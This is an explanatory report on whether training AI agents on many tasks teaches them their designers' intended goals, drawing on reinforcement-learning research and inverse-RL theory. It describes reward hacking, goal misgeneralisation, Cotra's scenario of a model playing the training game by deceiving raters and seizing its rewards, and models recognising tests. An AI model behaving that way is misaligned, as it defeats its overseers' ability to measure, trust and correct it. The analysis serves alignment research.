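# Does training on many tasks teach AI agents what their designers intended?

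## What is the difference between what a task rewards and what its designer intended?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated kitchen or a company's software, and receives a number, the reward, that depends on the outcome. Over many attempts, training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Robots and game-playing programs learn this way, as do the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

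A designer chooses a reward to represent what they want, but the two seldom match exactly, so an agent can score highly while doing something the designer would immediately reject. One proposed remedy is to train a single agent on many tasks, in the hope that it will learn from what the tasks have in common what people want from them. Sceptics reply that such an agent may only become better at earning rewards.

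### How an agent learns from reward

*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a household robot that throws out rubbish and mops floors. Suppose the robot's owner wants an empty bin and a clean floor, and also wants nothing broken and the cupboards closed. The robot is the agent. Its policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into its next movement, and is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The grader is whatever assigns the reward. Here it consists of a sensor in the bin, which gives one point when the bin is empty, and a ceiling camera, which gives another when it detects no dirt on the floor. As is usual in reinforcement learning, a point that comes sooner counts for slightly more. A task is the situation together with the scoring rule, which here means the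 kitchen, its bin and the grader.

At first the robot moves more or less at random. Occasionally an attempt ends with an empty bin by chance, the grader gives it a point, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the movements in that attempt more likely. After enough rounds the robot does its chores quickly and well, as far as the grader can measure. It has learned to do this from the score alone, without any description of the chores.

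Language models are trained in much the same loop. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They describe a task as a written prompt plus a grader, which is typically a set of software tests or a second model that judges the answer against a list of criteria. Training then uses the scored attempts to update the model's weights. Some algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, and if all of them receive the same score, the comparison doesn't show which approach was better. This matters a good deal for what an agent learns about its designer's wishes.

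The intended goal is everything the owner wants, whether or not the reward captures it. Sutton and Barto, in the teaching slides for the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, answer the question of whether a single number can express such a goal with "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". The robot's problem is easier to identify, because its reward contains no term for vases or cupboard doors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to everything else. If the shortest route to the bin runs through a vase, the robot gains a little by knocking it over. The owner could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets and the walls, and no one can list every possible breakage in advance. The paper suggests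 that the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

Glazer and colleagues turn this into a formula. They assume that the full reward for a task *t* is a sum,

*r*(*t*) = *r*(task *t*) + *r*(shared),

in which the task part says that the bin should be empty and the shared part stays the same from chore to chore: break nothing, close the cupboards, do not waste electricity. They regard the task part as fairly easy to write and the shared part as hard, because it has to cover so many cases. They call the shared part a "common-sense reward", although common sense in the usual meaning is background knowledge that an agent has, and a term in a reward function is something else.

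Researchers can measure the gap between what a task rewards and what its designer intended if they write down both as functions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a box-pushing puzzle that rewards the agent only for reaching a goal square. A separate performance function subtracts 5 points from that reward if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, from which no one can retrieve it. The agent trains on the reward, and the experimenters judge it by the performance function. Outside such puzzles, the problem exists because nobody has the performance function in written form.

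### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Suppose the robot learns to dump the bin's contents behind the sofa. The bin sensor registers an empty bin, the camera can't see behind the sofa, and the job takes ten seconds instead of the two minutes needed for a trip to the outside container. The grader would therefore score this as the best way to do the chore. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that covers messes with opaque material, or turns off its own vision so that it doesn't detect any.

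The best-known real case comes from a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, in which human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to meet them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet its average score was 20 percent above that of human players and higher than anyone could reach by completing the course normally.

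The learning algorithm had worked correctly. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) trace the fault to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it doesn't have to find the final goal by luck. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the extra rewards are potential-based. Roughly, each extra reward must equal the change in some measure of the agent's position, so that a boat that returns to where it started gains nothing, apart from a small effect of time. The rewards for hitting targets in CoastRunners lacked this property, so the boat gained reward on every lap of the lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues also note that a better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

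People who build training tasks for language models worry about the same failure. Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities of a good task, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One interviewee said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked".

Goal misgeneralisation can occur without such a flaw. Suppose the owner has a perfect grader that tracks where the rubbish ends up, counts breakages and checks the cupboard doors. Throughout training, the bin stands in the corner by the back door. One possible policy looks for the bin and empties it. Another drives to the corner and empties whatever container is there. Both earn the same score on every attempt, so the reward does not favour either. If the owner then moves the bin under the sink and puts a laundry basket in the corner, a robot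 with the corner policy will lift the basket without damaging it and throw out the laundry.

"Empty what stands in the corner" is a proxy goal, meaning that pursuing it earns about the same reward as the intended goal in training, but the two goals differ elsewhere. The rearranged kitchen is a distinguishing situation, one in which the two goals call for different actions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure as one in which the agent, in a new situation, still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. A robot that froze when it saw the moved bin, or bumped into the sink, would have failed in a more ordinary way, by lacking those capabilities. The paper says that which of several equally rewarded policies an agent learns depends on the model's built-in biases and on chance, such as its random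 starting weights.

More varied training affects the two failures differently. If the training adds kitchens with the bin in other places, the perfect grader withholds points from the corner policy, so the training corrects it. Homes with sofas also distinguish removing rubbish from hiding it, but the original camera-based grader gives hiding the higher reward, so more practice there makes the robot better at hiding. Extra variety helps directly only where the reward is right in the added situations. Otherwise, any help must come indirectly, from something the agent learned on other tasks.

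Not everyone draws the boundary in the same place. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so by their definition a bin that never moves is as much the designer's mistake as a camera that cannot see behind the sofa. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates "goal misspecification" from "goal misgeneralisation", and includes more diverse training environments among the potentially promising remedies for misaligned goals in general. The separation is useful for judging such remedies because we may learn little about one failure from a result about the other.

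### More levels, more tasks, more graders

Multi-task training means training one agent or model on many tasks, together or in sequence. Task diversity is how much those tasks differ in ways that matter for what the agent is meant to learn, which is easy to confuse with the number of tasks. If a robot trains in ten thousand kitchens with different wallpaper but the bin always by the back door, it gets no evidence on whether it should go to the bin or to the back door. It would get quite a lot from ten kitchens if the bin were in a different place in each.

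Which kind of task diversity matters also depends on what the training is for. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for "diversity in the difficulty of the tasks", so that a model always has something within reach to learn from. That is sensible advice for building skill, but a set of chores can range from easy to very hard without including any in which the robot's proxy conflicts with the owner's wishes.

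Designers who want to broaden training can add three different things, and reports of "more diverse training" do not always say which.

Designers can add levels, which are new instances of the same task under the same scoring rule, such as more kitchens or more bins. Whether this helps depends on what varies between the levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels of a platform game, all with a coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent did not seek it out.

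Designers can add tasks with their own scoring rules, such as watering the plants or laying the table. Glazer and colleagues use a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks that explicitly distinguishes new targets within a task, such as closing a drawer that stands in another spot, from separate tasks, such as reaching around a wall. Unlike extra levels, separate tasks change the immediate aim while largely keeping the same unwritten conditions. Amodei and colleagues observed in 2016 that a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should probably avoid knocking over the furniture.

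Designers can also add graders to the same task. The owner might install a second camera, weigh the outgoing rubbish or inspect the flat in person. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a combination of several rewards, such as their average or the lowest of them, may be harder to hack than any one alone, but they caution that some bad behaviours may still fool every grader. A second ceiling camera doesn't help if neither camera can see behind the sofa. Extra graders improve the measurement of a task the agent already has, so they don't help with the bin that always stands in the corner, where the measurement was already right.

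In its account of the boat race, OpenAI made an early case for adding tasks. It suggested that an agent might train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for this one, which would give more weight to finishing the race because that is usually the goal of racing games. OpenAI also warned that an agent trained on games where driving off the road has minor consequences might assume the same in a new setting where the consequences are more serious.

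### Representing, inferring and acting

An agent can "learn what its designer intended" in at least three senses, and the evidence for them comes from different kinds of tests.

An agent's behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether it *represents* the intended goal, for example whether anything in the robot's network distinguishes rubbish that has left the house from rubbish that is merely out of sight. Shah, Varma and colleagues say that their definition of goal misgeneralisation does not require the model to have an internal representation of a goal, so a robot that empties the laundry basket may still be able to tell a basket from a bin.

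An agent may or may not be able to *infer* the goal in a task it has never met. For example, a robot might be asked to clear a dining table, with a grader that checks only whether the table is bare. The table has sweet wrappers and somebody's phone on it. The owner wants the wrappers thrown out and the phone put aside, but hasn't said so. To work this out, the robot must combine the new task with what it learned from others, or with general knowledge of people and their belongings. A network could represent the owner's wishes about bins in detail and still contain no information about what the owner wants done with phones.

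An agent that has inferred what its designer intended may or may not act on it. A robot could correctly predict that its owner would object to rubbish behind the sofa and still put it there, because its training rewarded doing so. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST, writing about models that cheat on tests, defined cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood, or should have understood, that its solution broke the task's implicit expectations. This definition suits NIST's purpose of keeping test results valid, but we cannot learn from a count of such cases, however high, whether the models misread their instructions or disregarded them.

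*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a thought experiment about two very capable future systems. One does what its designers intend. The other pursues a different goal, but knows what the designers want and that they will penalise it for departing from that. This second system would pass any test of whether it can represent or infer the intended goal. The two behave identically in training and collect the same reward, so the designers cannot tell from the score which one they have built.

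## Why might many tasks reveal the intended goal, and why might they not?

A score on one task can't distinguish an agent that pursues the intended goal from an agent that pursues a good proxy for it. Scores on many tasks might, which was the idea behind OpenAI's suggestion of training the boat-racing agent on similar games. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Each reward is an imperfect sign of what the designer wants.
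2. The imperfections differ from task to task.
3. What the designer wants is what the tasks have in common.
4. Training favours one explanation that fits all the tasks over a separate explanation for each.

An agent trained on many flawed rewards might work out the intended goal if the flaws differ, much as someone can work out the text of a page from several bad photocopies smudged in different places. But if all the rewards share a flaw, comparing them may not reveal it, just as comparing photocopies doesn't recover text hidden by dirt on the copier's glass.

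### What the argument takes for granted

Almost everyone accepts that rewards are imperfect, but whether other tasks can make up for a flawed reward depends on the kind of flaw. If the reward leaves something out, as the household robot's leaves out vases, the robot might still learn to avoid breaking them from other chores in which it loses points for breakages. But when a reward favours the wrong thing, such as putting rubbish behind the sofa, other tasks also have to outweigh the bad lesson it teaches.

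Training on many tasks is more likely to reveal the intended goal if the graders have different flaws. An agent that hides rubbish may score well when a camera checks the room, but not when the score depends on the weight of what leaves the house. If each grader has a different flaw, each trick works on only a few tasks, while doing the job properly works on nearly all of them. However, graders often have the same makers, and a company may use one pool of human raters or one judging model for thousands of tasks, so the same flaws can recur. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes errors that human raters are likely to make whatever the task, such as rewarding answers that agree with their own mistaken beliefs, favouring quick fixes that cause problems later, and giving too little weight to rare disasters and to harms spread thinly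 over many people. She suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained a model in the 1400s, the model would probably have been rewarded more for hiding what it knew about the solar system than for reporting it.

Elementary statistics shows how much a common error matters. Suppose that every grader's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two graders have correlation ρ. The average of *n* graders then has an error with variance

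σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

As *n* grows, the term containing *n* shrinks towards zero, but ρ doesn't change. If ρ is 0.2, averaging a thousand graders still leaves about a fifth of a single grader's error variance. An agent that learns from many graders does something more complicated than averaging, but it can't remove an error that all of them make unless it has another source of knowledge about what people want.

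Designers could vary the raters as well as the tasks. In an appendix to her essay, Cotra considers using raters with many different values and areas of ignorance, and having a Republican score the model's conversations with a Democrat. Another suggestion is to have sixth-graders judge how honestly the model dealt with third-graders, ninth-graders judge how it dealt with sixth-graders, and so on, in the hope that the model learns always to be honest. Cotra objects that the series has to end with the best raters the designers can afford, who have blind spots too. A well-informed model could act as if those raters were always watching.

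The tasks also share more than the designer's wishes. Household chores might share the rule that nothing should get broken, but they also share a house, a robot body and a style of instruction. Most importantly, every task has a grader, so the goal "do whatever earns points here" fits all of them. And even an agent that has perfectly learned the wishes its owner has for every chore may not know the immediate aim of a new one.

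Language models offer the best support for the idea that training prefers one shared explanation. A model could memorise examples to predict a single narrow kind of text, such as wedding announcements in the *New York Times*, and could use crude statistics to predict many kinds moderately well. Cotra argues that neither method can predict many kinds of text very accurately, so training pushes the model towards general principles of physics, cause and effect, and psychology. A similar pressure might act on goals, since one goal that covers a thousand chores is more compact than a thousand habits. But a large network can store a great many habits, and Cotra notes that some strong game-playing programs arguably memorised long lists of specific moves. The most compact explanation of the rewards may also be "whatever the raters will like", which fits the rewards as well as the designer's intention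 does when the raters are right, and better when they are wrong.

### Eight proxy goals, as an illustration

Invented numbers can illustrate the argument and its weak point. Suppose an agent has learned one task, and eight proxy goals explain its reward there as well as the intended goal does. Each further task has a 0.3 probability of exposing any given proxy, meaning that the task contains a distinguishing situation in which following the proxy reduces reward. If these exposures are independent, a proxy survives *n* further tasks with probability 0.7^*n*, so an average of 8 × 0.7^*n* proxies remain, or about 1.3 after 5 tasks and 0.2 after 10.

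Suppose also that on 5 percent of tasks, the grader withholds reward from an agent that does what the designer wanted. The probability that an agent pursuing the intended goal is rewarded on all *n* tasks is then 0.95^*n*.

| Further tasks | Proxy goals left, on average | Probability that the intended goal has lost no reward | Reward lost by the goal "score well with the grader" |
|---|---|---|---|
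| 5 | 1.3 | 0.77 | none |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.60 | none |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.36 | none |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.006 | none |

Training on varied tasks quickly rules out the eight proxies, but it can't rule out the goal of scoring well with the grader. An agent with that goal does whatever earns the reward, even when the grader is mistaken, so no task can expose it. After 100 tasks, an agent pursuing the intended goal would almost certainly have lost some reward to the grader's mistakes, and only a score-seeking agent would have lost none.

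A less strict rule would keep any goal that explains most of the rewards. Over 100 tasks, the intended goal would earn full reward on about 95, a typical proxy on about 70 and score-seeking on all 100. This still separates the intended goal from the proxies, but score-seeking fits the rewards best.

The number of tasks needed depends heavily on the chance that each task exposes a proxy. If that chance is 0.3, six further tasks bring the average number of surviving proxies below one. If the tasks are so similar that the chance is only 0.03, it takes 69 tasks, and in kitchens where the bin never moves, the chance is zero.

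Formal work on hidden goals defines this kind of elimination precisely, but neural networks are not trained that way. Training adjusts weights a little at a time rather than striking hypotheses off a list, so a robot that loses points for driving to the corner of one kitchen may learn to look for the bin in that kitchen and still drive to the corner in every other. Training can also strengthen only what the agent actually does. An agent may therefore never learn a goal that would score perfectly on every training task if it never acts on anything like that goal, and this possibility is central to the dispute about score-seeking.

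### Vague targets and measurable ones

More capable agents may also need less exact instructions. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued this against Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, who had described a future in which systems trained by trial and error steer society towards goals that are easy to measure. In one of Christiano's examples, law enforcement creates a false sense of security by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Ngo thought that a system general enough to bring this about would also be easier to train towards a vague target. People can follow vague instructions in unfamiliar work after very few examples, and he saw no reason why general AI systems would be limited to crude metrics.

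Ngo later added a note to his post saying that he no longer fully endorsed the section containing the argument about vague targets. In that section, he had read Christiano as warning only about competitive pressure to use narrow systems, without goals of their own, that developers train on easily measured metrics. Christiano replied that he had not meant to limit his warning to such systems. Ngo still defended a version of the argument in the discussion that followed.

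That version depends on multi-task training. Ngo expected developers to train a model to follow a wide range of instructions on tasks with quick feedback, and then to use it for work that takes months or years. He argued that varied examples could specify "follow instructions" reasonably well, but that developers could not supply enough examples to specify a motive as particular as "reduce reports of crime". He also pointed out that a model acts on what it observes, which includes instructions but need not include its reward. A goal framed in terms of what people intend therefore seems more natural for it to form than one framed in terms of their ratings. The two goals lead to different behavior when the model can fool people, which it would be bad at for most of its training.

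Christiano accepted that a motive might carry over from short tasks to long ones, but it may not be the motive the designers intended. He called it "completely unclear" that generalising to longer tasks implies generalising from what can be measured to what can't. A model that has learned to do whatever its instructor would rate highly can do the same on a ten-year project. On the training tasks, it would probably score higher than a model that follows instructions regardless of how anyone will rate the result.

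They also disagreed about whether people would notice. Ngo expected developers to check a deployed system far more thoroughly than they score any training example, perhaps with whole academic disciplines studying its effects for years. He thought a model that hadn't been trained against those checks would have had little practice at fooling them. Christiano expected a much smaller gap between training scores and later checks. He thought they were the same kind of thing, and that both differed from what people really want, which nobody can define cleanly enough to test for.

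Christiano was nevertheless fairly hopeful. He said he often argued that people who really try have at least a 25 or 50 percent chance of getting some "nice" generalisation, such as friendliness, but he was equally willing to argue against optimists that the chance is at most 50 or 75 percent. These are rough judgements from an exchange of comments, and neither man had an experiment that could settle the matter. Towards the end, Ngo observed that much of the argument depended on the idea of a "natural" generalisation, which to his knowledge nobody had explored properly.

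### An agent that models its raters

Cotra starts from much the same recipe, which she calls "human feedback on diverse tasks", and concludes that it teaches an agent to model the people who score it. In her scenario, an imaginary company called Magma trains a model named Alex first to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers, and finally by reinforcement learning on mathematics, games, software, general questions and business advice. The scores come from human judgement and automatic measures. Cotra assumes that Magma builds the most powerful model it can, that the recipe scales up to a model able to do frontier research, and that Magma makes only basic, obvious safety efforts. She makes these assumptions to see what follows from them, and says she mainly expects development to be slower and messier.

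In her argument, varied tasks give Alex evidence about its own training. Alex deals with human raters in many of its tasks and sees what they reward. It learns to program, and some of the programs it writes train other models. She argues that by the end of training, Alex would understand its position as well as an employee understands their workplace, including what its raters like to hear. Researchers call this understanding situational awareness.

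A model in this position can predict when the raters will be wrong, and it then scores higher by giving the answer they expect than by giving the true one. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game". The model looks as helpful and safe as it can, but knowingly disregards what the researchers intended whenever that earns more reward. Magma can fix the cases it notices, but each fix changes what earns reward, and the model still aims for reward. Honesty can at best earn as much reward as the training game, and only if Magma removes every training situation in which the model could tell that dishonesty would earn more.

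Varied training may lead a model to manipulate people less often if it leaves the model unable to tell a normal conversation from a trap, or one kind of rater from another. But variety also makes simple habits less useful. On a narrow set of tasks, a careful designer might arrange things so that a habit of being helpful and honest always earns the most reward. On a very broad set with many tricky cases, a model may do better by working out how to get the most reward from each one. The additional tasks would then train the kind of reasoning that the designer hoped to avoid.

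Cotra emphasises that such a model would be generalising well in the usual sense, because it would keep doing in new situations what it did in training. She expects it to seize control of its own rewards once its designers no longer understand its work well enough to stop it. If she is right, larger models and broader data, the standard remedies for goal misgeneralisation, would not reduce this risk.

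Cotra's argument depends heavily on how often raters reward dishonesty more than honesty, and how often the model can tell when they will. She supports her view on this with examples and analogies, such as students who write what a professor wants to read. Her argument also assumes that training finds the strategy that scores best. Honesty might be simpler for a network to learn, but she replies that it would be reckless to count on training being powerful enough to produce such a capable model yet weak in just the way that would keep it honest.

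### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner denies that selecting agents for high reward produces agents that pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose reward over completing the task when it could have only one. Our household robot would be one if it preferred a false "empty" signal from the bin sensor to an empty bin.

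Turner argues that training strengthens whatever in the network led to a rewarded action. When someone presses a button to reward a robot for binning rubbish, that is probably something that recognises rubbish and something that moves an arm towards it. Training strengthens reasoning about the button only if such reasoning helped to produce the action. Turner asks why we shouldn't equally expect the robot to become obsessed with blue walls if the rubbish happens to be in a blue room. Training selects for anything that regularly accompanies reward, including binned rubbish, as strongly as it selects for reward itself. He compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who care about other things.

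A robot that already cares about clean floors would have a reason not to press the button, even once it understood what the button does. Pressing it would train the robot to press it again, and the floors would stay dirty. On this view, early tasks can settle the agent's goal before the agent is clever enough to think about its reward.

Turner concedes that training on many tasks could strengthen a habit of working out what earns reward. Solving a maze and writing a sonnet strengthen different skills, but both could reinforce this habit. He adds that selection equally favours agents that simply do the rewarded activities. In a later note, he limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that adjust a policy directly from its rewards, without a model of the environment. He also wrote that he had not yet analysed what changes if the agent starts as a pretrained language model, as most of today's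 agents do.

In the comments on the essay, Christiano replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world tends to get more reward by choosing actions because they will lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour seeking reward. Steve Byrnes answered that an agent that already likes completing tasks, and knows how training will change it, might avoid the experiences that would teach it to seek reward instead. Lukas Finnveden thought Turner's view plausible if reward almost always matches the task, except when an agent seizes control of the reward. He found it less plausible if small mismatches are everywhere, as they may be with human ratings, because the agent could then almost always get slightly more reward by thinking about its raters.

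In the illustration, that mismatch is the 5 percent of tasks on which the grader errs. If the error rate were zero, the rewards would not favor score-seeking over the intended goal. As it rises, an agent gains more by thinking about the grader, and whether it keeps a goal it learned earlier depends on how firmly that goal has settled. Nobody in the discussion had measurements of the error rate or of how firmly goals settle, though experimenters have since begun to test how far reward hacking spreads between tasks.

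Turner's argument doesn't show that training on many tasks would reveal the intended goal either. If agents come to pursue something that accompanied reward in training, the intended goal is one candidate among many. Cotra makes a similar point about an agent with motives other than reward. A wish to help people would have raised its score early in training, but so would curiosity or a liking for speed, and the rewards alone don't favour one over the others.

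### Why ability might travel further than intentions

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares used "sharp left turn" to name the worry that an AI system's capabilities will suddenly extend to new kinds of situation while its alignment (the match between what it pursues and what people intend) does not. A more detailed argument for this asymmetry, from 2026, starts from what different training tasks have in common.

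Nearly all training tasks reward general ability, even when something goes wrong. If a developer means to teach a model weather records and loads the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model still ends up knowing more. Cheating a well-built checker may take persistence and ingenuity, so a model that learns to cheat learns those too. But only carefully designed signals point a model towards what people want, and a small mistake in them can teach it something else. If raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, a sincere model scores lower on every task they judge. Adding more tasks judged this way would make the model more capable but no more sincere.

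After training, a model may also correct mistakes in ability more easily than mistakes in values. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that calculations with logarithms give answers starting with 2. If it uses the rule to design a bridge, the bridge will perform badly in a simulated storm, and the model can trace the fault because its goal is a bridge that stands. Suppose instead that it learned from its raters to be nice, but also to make people dependent on it when it can. No failed simulation would expose this habit, and if the model examined it, it would evaluate the habit using its existing values, which already include making people dependent.

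This account of why varied tasks train ability so reliably is persuasive, but its claim that graders generally push values away from what designers intended is supported by plausible examples, not a count of how often this happens. Others argue that alignment may generalize further than capability, because an agent with sound principles can apply them as soon as it understands a new situation, as some people do. A model that aimed at whatever its designers intend could treat a misunderstanding of their wishes as a factual error and correct it as it would a mistake about the logarithm. But training would first have to give the model that aim, and whether varied tasks can do that is the question this report is examining.

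Another proposal from 2026 is to choose the variety of training tasks deliberately. The argument for it compares alignment to recognizing forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines will probably recognize one with four. It may fail on two or six, and a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is even less like the forks it has seen. Conversations with a chatbot are like the ordinary forks, while decisions about whether to evade human control, or how a system should reason about its own goals, are very different from those conversations. The proposal is to add such decisions to training, in varied and deliberately difficult cases. In the illustration, this would raise the 0.3 for the proxies that matter most.

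Commenters objected that Anthropic seemed to have tried something similar with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that the model became more likely to recognise when it was being tested. If so, some of its good behaviour may depend on that recognition. The author agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired and suggested, without much confidence, that more varied contexts might help.

It's also hard to know what to vary, because nobody has a list of the ways in which moral situations differ for a language model. A model may well have learned both a general notion of honesty and a narrower one that applies only when someone can tell whether an answer is honest. Rewards for honest answers could mainly strengthen the narrower notion, and adding a thousand more questions would not correct this if the raters can check every answer.

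## How much can several tasks prove about a hidden goal?

Theorists have asked what a learner could prove about a hidden goal under ideal conditions. They usually study inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner watches a person who already pursues the goal and infers a reward function that would explain the person's behavior. This is better evidence than a grader's scores, so the theorems apply only by analogy to an agent trained on scores. They still show exactly which properties of a set of tasks help identify the goal and which assumptions the results depend on.

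### Why one task fits many rewards

Suppose the household robot watches its owner walk from the sofa to the bin, going round a vase on the way. She may value the vase, or she may like the view from the longer route. A reward of zero everywhere is also consistent with her walk, because it makes every route equally good. Ng and Russell (*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, 2000) described the set of rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal, and found it large. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but this doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward is the right one.

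Part of the ambiguity comes from potential-based shaping, the kind of extra reward that the boat race lacked. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, meaning each complete situation the agent can be in. Then add to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ the amount

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Over a whole walk these additions cancel. What one step adds for arriving in a state, the next step subtracts for leaving it, and the total is −Φ(start) whichever route the walker takes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such additions never change which policy is best. Apart from rescaling the reward, they are also the only changes that are safe without further knowledge of the environment.

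Shaped rewards stay harmless as long as the learner makes them depend on where a move leads. Suppose stepping forward in the hall brings the owner closer to the bin, and a shaped reward gives 3 for it. A learner could record this as "stepping forward in the hall is worth 3", which explains her behaviour perfectly. If she then moves the bin to the other end of the flat, the recorded reward still favours stepping forward, and the robot walks the wrong way.

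*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) therefore distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity doesn't need to be resolved, because it makes no difference to the best behaviour in any environment. For example, the best behaviour stays the same if every reward is doubled or the same constant is added to all of them. The ambiguity about the hall is experimental, because behaviour in some other environment would settle it. More tasks can help only with the experimental kind.

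### What a detour reveals

Suppose the owner loses 1 point for each step she takes and an unknown number of points if a vase breaks. In one room she takes a 3-step detour to spare the vase, so the loss from breaking it must be at least 3 points. In another room she lets the vase fall rather than take a 6-step detour, so the loss is at most 6 points. Together, the two tasks narrow the possible loss from an unlimited range to between 3 and 6 points.

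A hundred more tasks in rooms without a vase would not narrow the interval. The furniture, lighting and chore may differ, but how much the owner values a vase doesn't affect any choice she makes there. A hundred more 3-step detours would not narrow it either. A single 4-step detour would, whichever way she decided, and a robot that could arrange its own tasks would always test a value near the middle of the remaining interval. If it could also fine-tune the choice with small payments, seven such tests would shrink the interval's width from 3 to about 0.02.

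Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this kind of reasoning into general theorems. They write the person's reward in each task as the sum of a known task reward and an unknown reward shared across tasks, the same split that Glazer and colleagues later used with simulated robot arms. In their example, a car's task reward covers parking parallel to the kerb, while the shared reward covers general good driving. A car given only the task reward might park perfectly parallel but block in the cars next to it.

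In the most favourable case, the agent chooses the tasks and sets up an environment where, from each state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state worth zero. By adjusting the task reward, the agent can test a guess about every state at once, since the person stays only where the unknown value is at least as high as the guess requires. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values for every state. If the values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. In practice, a robot can't stage every choice, and some of the values that matter most concern accidents that nobody would set up on purpose.

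In the harder case, the agent has no control over which tasks it gets, and they can come in any order, even the least helpful one. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, it counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what they would have done. The algorithm keeps all the rewards that haven't been ruled out inside an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with one dimension for each of the *d* unknown values, and the agent acts as if the centre were the true reward. Each mistake rules out everything on one side of a plane through the centre. The algorithm then draws the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining half and uses its centre for the next task.

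After each mistake, the new ellipsoid has at most *e*^(−1/(2(*d* + 1))) times the volume of the old one. The volume can't shrink for ever, because the algorithm never discards a small region around the true reward. Amin and colleagues conclude that the number of mistakes is at most

2*d*(*d* + 1) log(4√*d*/ε).

With a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to about 1,065 mistakes for ten unknown values and about 121,000 for a hundred. These are worst cases, and a better algorithm might make fewer mistakes. But the paper also proves that, for any algorithm, the worst-case number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to *d* log(1/ε).

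The bound limits how many mistakes the agent makes, but not when it makes them. A robot could work faultlessly for years in rooms without vases, then break the first vase it encounters. If the agent keeps getting the same task, it can behave perfectly after one demonstration by copying it, while learning little about the shared reward. A long record without mistakes is therefore weak evidence that an agent has found the goal. Amin and colleagues show that the agent's estimate of the reward must be accurate once no possible task could produce another mistake, but an agent that doesn't choose its tasks can't make sure it reaches that point.

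The person must also notice the mistakes. Amin and colleagues say that if a policy is worse than it should be and the person doesn't realise it, this arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for small inefficiencies, but it would also excuse the robot that hides rubbish behind the sofa.

### When two environments are enough

Another line of work keeps the reward fixed and changes the surroundings. It needs an assumption about how people choose. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for spreading choices over several actions. Such a person takes good actions often and poor ones occasionally, according to

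log π(*a*|*s*) = (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*))/λ.

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, and λ is the weight of the bonus. *Q* is the value of taking that action and then continuing as well as possible, and *V* is the value of being in the state. How often a person takes each action shows how much better one action is than another. Watching someone who always took the best action would not reveal this.

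However, *Q* combines an action's immediate reward with the value of what it leads to later, and we can't separate the two using the frequencies alone. Cao and colleagues prove that for any values we assign to the states, some reward function produces exactly the observed behaviour. This is possible because there are more unknown rewards than independent facts about the behaviour. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the behaviour gives us only 300 independent facts, leaving 100 unknowns.

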